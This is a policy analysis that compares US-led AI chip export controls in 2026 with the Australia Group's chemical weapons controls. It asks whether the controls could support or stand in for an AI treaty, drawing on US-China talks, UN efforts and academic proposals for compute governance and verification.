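China's output of AI chips is also disputed. In June 2025 the head of BIS told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model in 2026. The first figure came from an official defending the controls and the second was a company's plan, so neither is a reliable count of production. Chip counts alone would also be misleading, because Huawei's chips have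 been less powerful than Nvidia's best.

By August 2026 Chinese chips dominated the home market, according to James. Nvidia has long argued that export controls cause this by giving Chinese competitors a protected market. This is partly right, but in 2026 the Chinese government was itself keeping out H200s that the United States had approved. It had also made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years before 2022, much as Iraq had with precursors before 1984. Controls on equipment have the opposite effect, because they make it harder for Chinese factories to replace imported chips.

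American developers have kept a lead in AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into a single index, found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models since 2023 had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That measurement is out of date because developers in both countries have since released much stronger models. The index also excludes unreleased models, and developers can tune a model to do well on known tests.

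The lead alone does not show that the controls work. American companies also had an earlier start and more money to spend on computing, and Chinese developers can narrow the gap by learning from published research and from the outputs of American models. However, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He had little reason to flatter American policy, although a developer may find it convenient to blame a chip shortage.

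In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which came close to the best American models of the time, on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and could sell it in China until BIS tightened the limits in October 2023. V3 is therefore evidence of how much a Chinese developer could do with chips that the first rule did not cover. It is a poor test of the stricter rules that followed, though people commonly cited DeepSeek's success to argue that the controls had failed.

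## Whether chip controls could stand in for an AI treaty under negotiation

### What governments are negotiating

Chip controls would currently be standing in for a treaty that governments do not seem to have begun writing. There is no public sign of a negotiating mandate or a government's proposed text for a treaty limiting the most capable AI systems. When the Australia Group's founders met in Brussels in 1985, by contrast, negotiators in Geneva had a mandate to work out a chemical weapons ban and an American draft to start from.

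The most important talks are between the United States and China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two had just held their first dialogue on AI. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, as the title of Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) indicates. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

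Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump announced they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

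The United Nations has a broader effort under way that is also unfinished. At a summit in Barbados in November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wants it in place by next year, with independent oversight. The summit's purpose was to find common principles that states could adapt to their own systems, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. It did not aim at a treaty or binding rules.

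Calls for binding rules are more concrete on autonomous weapons. In September, ministers and UN officials urged states to open treaty negotiations at a conference in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Such a treaty would restrict how armies use AI but would not limit the training of powerful models, which chip controls mainly affect.

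An agreement on AI training looks distant. VOA reports that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely, though Trump and Xi might cooperate on the most dangerous risks (*The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*). Miotti (2026) wants an outright ban on superintelligence (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*), but neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have proposed one.

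### Proposals that build on the controls

Researchers have gone further than governments in working out how export controls might grow into an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that do not comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Under the proposed agreement, a new international AI agency would develop safety rules, and the parties would refuse to sell large quantities of the best chips to any state that did not follow them, though that state could buy again once it complied.

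Belfield would start with steps that suppliers can take among themselves. They would give each advanced chip an identity number and record its sales in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies. They would then add random audits and a rule that the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip. Later chips would have security features, such as a way to verify their location. Suppliers would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last step. For several years, the agreement would therefore look much like the present export controls with better record-keeping.

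Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, and the nuclear example supports him. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but its member states did not agree on a model for inspections until the early 1970s.

The plan also assumed that supplier states would regulate AI at home first. It relied partly on the American order that required developers to report their largest training runs, but Ansari notes that the government revoked the order in January 2025. American companies have since signed an accord with Trump that The Brussels Times describes as mainly self-regulation. The United States would thus be asking importers to accept binding rules that it does not apply to its own developers.

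*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting any training run above an agreed amount of computation. It would limit producers as well as buyers. Its measures include export controls and a ceiling on how many high-performance chips factories may make, which would leave fewer chips for American developers too. An oversight body, which could be a treaty organisation or "a coordinated regime among major chip-producing nations", would keep a registry and inspect suppliers. The second version would resemble the Australia Group in its membership, but the Group has never inspected anyone or limited production. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that their plan does not assume the political will for it already exists.

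Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could check on each other under an agreement. They argue that export controls would help by concentrating chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to take part in monitoring. They also suggest that international cooperation may not be necessary if strong export controls and very strong security around trained models preserve the American lead. The US government could then control the most advanced AI through its own laws, at least in the short term.

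In that scenario, export controls would replace a treaty instead of preparing for one. This arrangement would work only if Washington regulated its developers and no other country caught up. By early 2026, Chinese models were only months behind American ones.

Verification is also a problem for all of these plans. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them into data centres. Most of the other methods that Scher and Thiergart examine need years of research, including a meter built into each chip to record how much computation the chip has done. Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become widespread enough. If work began in December 2026, they would reach that point some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that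 chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated for long enough.

### Chip controls and the Group compared

The table compares the chip controls of December 2026 with the Group from its first meeting in 1985 to the pledge of August 1992.

| | Australia Group, 1985 to 1992 | Chip controls, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior norm | The Geneva Protocol banned use of the weapons | No agreed ban on developing any kind of AI model |
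| Aim | To avoid helping anyone make chemical weapons, and later biological ones | Mainly to limit China's advanced AI, especially for military use |
| Target's role in the talks | The treaty could enter into force without Iraq | China is one of the two main parties |
| Supplier concentration | 15 states at first, with many firms | One to three firms at many steps, in a handful of places |
| Substitutes | New suppliers abroad and Iraq's own precursor plants | Chinese chips, smuggling, rented computing and more efficient training |
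| Limits on suppliers themselves | None in the Group, but the treaty draft would ban their stocks | None in the controls, and no treaty draft |
| Promise to lift controls | The pledge of August 1992 | None |

### What the controls could contribute

Chip suppliers are in a stronger position than chemical suppliers were. Belfield counts between six and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, but only one to three for many steps in making advanced chips. The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Iraq could turn to chemical suppliers in Asia and Latin America after 1985, but a buyer of the most advanced lithography machines can get them only from the Netherlands.

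Such concentration also makes an arrangement fragile. If one of the Group's first fifteen states had stopped requiring export licences, Iraq would have gained one more seller among many, but if the Dutch government stopped controlling lithography machines, the other suppliers' licences could not make up for it. The United States might still prevent some sales by claiming authority over American technology in the machines, but that would mean coercing an ally, and a group founded on voluntary commitments could hardly rely on coercion for long.

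Chip suppliers, like the Group, can act quickly. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and the EU license exports of some of these goods under existing laws. They could align their control lists and report refusals to one another without ratifying a treaty.

The controls could also give negotiators more time. Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile usefully because newer generations soon overtake them. A developer that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying. A chemical weapons programme, by contrast, can buy much of its material early, as Syria may have done. But a delay is much less useful if nobody negotiates during it. Diplomats in Geneva were drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention while the Group's controls raised Iraq's costs. The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to exchange warnings and testing methods, which could help in an emergency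 but would not limit what either builds.

Control over access to chips also gives suppliers some influence over other importers. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers without effective rules on advanced AI. Both might accept inspections in return for a reliable supply. On 20 November, however, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he carries this out, the United States will have less to offer.

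Some politicians would rather use the influence of buyers. According to dpa-AFX, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept common principles on AI security before they can sell in a market. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, who want countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU members to demand safety tests and independent audits. Conditions on market access could put pressure on both American and Chinese developers, which export controls cannot do because American developers do not need an export licence to buy chips for use at home.

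Making access to chips conditional on safety rules would also revive an old complaint. Belfield expects critics to call his agreement an unfair divide between states that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and states that are not. The divide could depend on wealth as well as conduct, because a poor country might want to follow every rule but be unable to run the inspections that would qualify it for chips. Mediafax reports that a UN official at the Barbados summit said high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents, while low-income countries have only six.

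### The missing prohibition

In 1984, a licensing officer who refused to send thiodiglycol to Iraq could cite a treaty that Iraq had joined and broken. An officer who refuses to send AI chips to China has no comparable rule to cite. The closest is the unwritten understanding about human involvement in military decisions, which does not help the officer decide whether a Chinese company may buy 10,000 chips to train a language model. The officer has to base the refusal on the American government's judgment of its own security.

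The United States is restricting something that its own companies are racing to improve, which makes it harder to persuade other suppliers. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, who concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but Bessent's remarks support this reading.

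Suppliers could answer that they should not wait for a formal ban before acting against a serious danger. That is a reasonable argument for national controls, but a weaker one for controls aimed at one country, since a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous wherever a company trained it.

### China as target and negotiating partner

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force without Iraq, Libya or Syria. Their absence weakened it, but it could still bind the countries with the largest stockpiles. An AI treaty without China would leave out one of the two countries that matter most, and the United States would have little reason to accept limits under it.

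Chip controls complicate relations between the United States and China. The new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries had opposed it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Belfield lists Chinese objections to chip controls, general antagonism and American fears of espionage as obstacles to bringing China into an AI agency. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely.

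So far the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. They agreed to their dialogue while the restrictions were in force, and Beijing's account of the November meeting did not mention chips, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). A dialogue requires very little of either side, but under a binding agreement China would have to open its data centres to inspectors while a leading party to the agreement was trying to limit the number of chips in them.

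Belfield replies that his agreement would at least offer China a way out of the restrictions if it accepted safeguards. When he wrote this in 2024, China could not legally buy chips close to the best available. The United States has since approved sales of the H200 to China without any known commitment on AI safety in return, so China now has less reason to accept conditions for chips of that class.

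### The suppliers' own AI

The chip controls do not limit what American companies train at home. Some of the Group's founders also kept weapons while denying other countries the ingredients, but the treaty draft in Geneva gave those countries some reason to believe that this inequality would end. Chip suppliers have no similar draft to offer other countries as reassurance.

Chip controls may also affect how much suppliers want a treaty. The talks on biological weapons gave little sign that export controls had made the Australia Group's participants indifferent to verification. The temptation to do without a treaty is probably stronger with AI, because chip controls are meant to preserve a lead, and a treaty limiting training would limit the leader too. Al Ramiah and colleagues' ceiling on chip production would meet the fairness objection, but it would require supplier governments to hold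 back one of their most profitable industries.

### Substitutes

Trump argued that controls encourage substitutes. "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves," he said of China and chips. Bessent said China had placed few orders for the H200 because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".

If both are right, the controls gain some years but weaken over that time. Iraq was similarly developing its own production of precursors before the Gulf War, and China starts with a much larger industry than Iraq had.

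Developers can also reduce their need for advanced chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better training methods to make any fixed limit on computation outdated, and propose that experts revise it regularly. Scher and Thiergart add that several data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run. Suppliers would then have to worry about fairly small shipments, which would bring many more ordinary buyers into the licensing system.

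### Controls as a bargaining chip

An American administration can loosen most chip controls without anyone else's approval, and it is doing so during a trade dispute. The United States wants China to buy more farm goods and relax its restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Dan Wang of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, counts "the easing of the technology embargo" among China's gains from recent dealings with Trump. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he wanted China to have only "older chips" and would also accept selling it none.

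No buyer is known to have got a precursor removed from the Group's list by bargaining in this way. All participants would have to agree to the removal, and each has treaty duties not to assist a weapons programme.

Yet suppliers that want to use chips to obtain inspections must be willing to lift the controls for states that admit inspectors. The danger is that they will trade access to chips for something else first. The United States, for example, might lift controls in return for a large Chinese order for soybeans, which would please American farmers but not make AI safer.

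### What a pledge for chips would say

In August 1992, 22 participants in the Group undertook to review their controls with the aim of removing them for states that complied with the new treaty. Rewritten for chips, their promise might read:

> The supplier states undertake to review their controls on AI chips in light of how the agreement is implemented, with the aim of removing them for parties that fully comply with it.

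The immediate problem is what "the agreement" would refer to. In 1992 the participants meant a treaty whose text was almost final. A pledge today could only refer to something smaller, such as joint tests before developers release new models, or inspections to count the chips in large data centres. That might be enough to start with. It would have to cover the suppliers' own data centres too, since the 22 states in 1992 had promised to be among the treaty's original signatories themselves.

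China would also want more precise wording than developing states got in 1992, because the Group's participants never relaxed their list of precursors for complying states. A credible pledge on chips would set the date of the first review, leave the judgment to a body outside US control, and specify how many chips, and of what performance, a complying state could buy without a licence.

Suppliers would also worry, because they cannot take back chips after delivery if the buyer stops complying. They could ship the chips in stages, each after a successful inspection. They could also rent out computing instead, since a data centre can cut off access within minutes. Rental would probably be the safer first concession, but in November the United States tightened its rules on such access for Chinese companies.

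Other importers should be able to claim the same benefit. If suppliers relaxed controls only for China, a compliant buyer in Brazil or Indonesia could complain that it was denied the same relief because it posed less of a threat.

An American president also might not be able to keep such a promise. A bill now before Congress would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, making it harder for the administration to exchange them for trade concessions. But the administration might also need Congress to change the law before it could offer the chips in return for inspections.
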